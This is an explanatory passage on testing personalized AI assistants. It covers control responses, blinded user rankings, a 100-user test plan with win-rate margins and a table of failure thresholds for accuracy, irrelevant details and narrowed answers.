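An end-to-end test starts with a user's request and ends with that user's judgment of the finished response. The first control is a response from the same model when it is given no personal information about the user. This should be the response the developer would otherwise ship, since a deliberately bland one is too easy to beat.

Testers should also compare each user's personalized response with one made for another person, chosen at random. If users like both equally, the system may have found a style that suits everyone, or it may just write longer and warmer responses whenever it has any user history. Testers should swap only the tastes and keep the facts about the user. Otherwise, a response that mentions a dog the user doesn't have will lose because of that error rather than because it reflects someone else's tastes.

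The user then chooses without knowing which response is which. Random order and identical formatting help, but a phrase such as "since you're a nurse" reveals which one is personalized. Testers can mark responses that contain such phrases and analyze them separately. A reward model can't yet replace the user in this test. When Zhang and colleagues trained several on annotators' ratings of personalized responses, the models' scores correlated only about 0.3 with human ratings, similar to the better LLM judges. Those judges also overrate personalization.

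Finally, the test needs questions where personalization should not change the substance of the answer, such as those asking for a sum, a safe dose or the date of an election.

### A test plan for one assistant

Suppose an assistant learns from a user's past choices and adapts the length, tone and suggestions of its responses. To test it, researchers recruit 100 users whose data wasn't used to develop it. Each user makes 20 choices for the assistant to learn from, then submits 12 real requests where the best response can depend on taste. For each request, the user sees three unlabeled responses (one personalized for them, one generic and one personalized for another user) and ranks them, with ties allowed. Two weeks later, they rank four of the sets again in a new order.

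This gives 1,200 rankings. The win rate is the share of rankings in which the personalized response ranks higher, with ties counting as half. If each person's rankings are slightly correlated (0.1), the 95 percent margin of error is about ±4 percentage points, and a system with a true win rate of 56 percent has about a four in five chance of passing. The testers write down the following standards before collecting data.

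| Check | Sample | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized against generic | 1,200 rankings | Win rate below about 54%, so that the margin includes 50% |
| Personalized against another user's | The same 1,200 rankings | The same |
| Users it serves worst | The 25 users with the lowest win rates on their first six requests, scored against generic on the other six | Win rate below about 40% |
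| Facts | 1,000 questions, each with and without a random user's profile | The data can't rule out a drop in accuracy of more than 2 points |
| Irrelevant details | 200 of those answers, read by people | More than 10 contain one |
| Reversed preferences | 200 questions whose answers don't depend on the user | The conclusion changes at least 10 times more often than when the same profile runs twice |
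| Narrowed answers | 200 advice requests, two per user, with five options per response | On average, at least half an option fewer that the user wants to know about than in the generic response |

The margin for facts is about ±1.2 points if personalization changes whether the answer is right on 4 percent of questions. For the last check, testers mix the options from all the responses into one list, and the user marks those worth knowing about without seeing which response they came from. The exact limits are matters of judgment. The limit for facts should be stricter than 2 points for a medical assistant, and the limit on irrelevant details could be looser for a recipe assistant.

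The assistant passes only if it avoids all seven failures. The testers shouldn't average the seven results into one score, because a high win rate would then hide wrong answers.

If the personalized responses beat the generic ones but not those made for another user, the developer has probably found a better default and can offer it to everyone without storing users' histories. If they beat neither, the repeated rankings help explain why. Users who rank the responses the same way twice have preferences that the assistant missed. If their rankings mostly change, they may not care much about the differences between these responses, and a better reward model wouldn't help.
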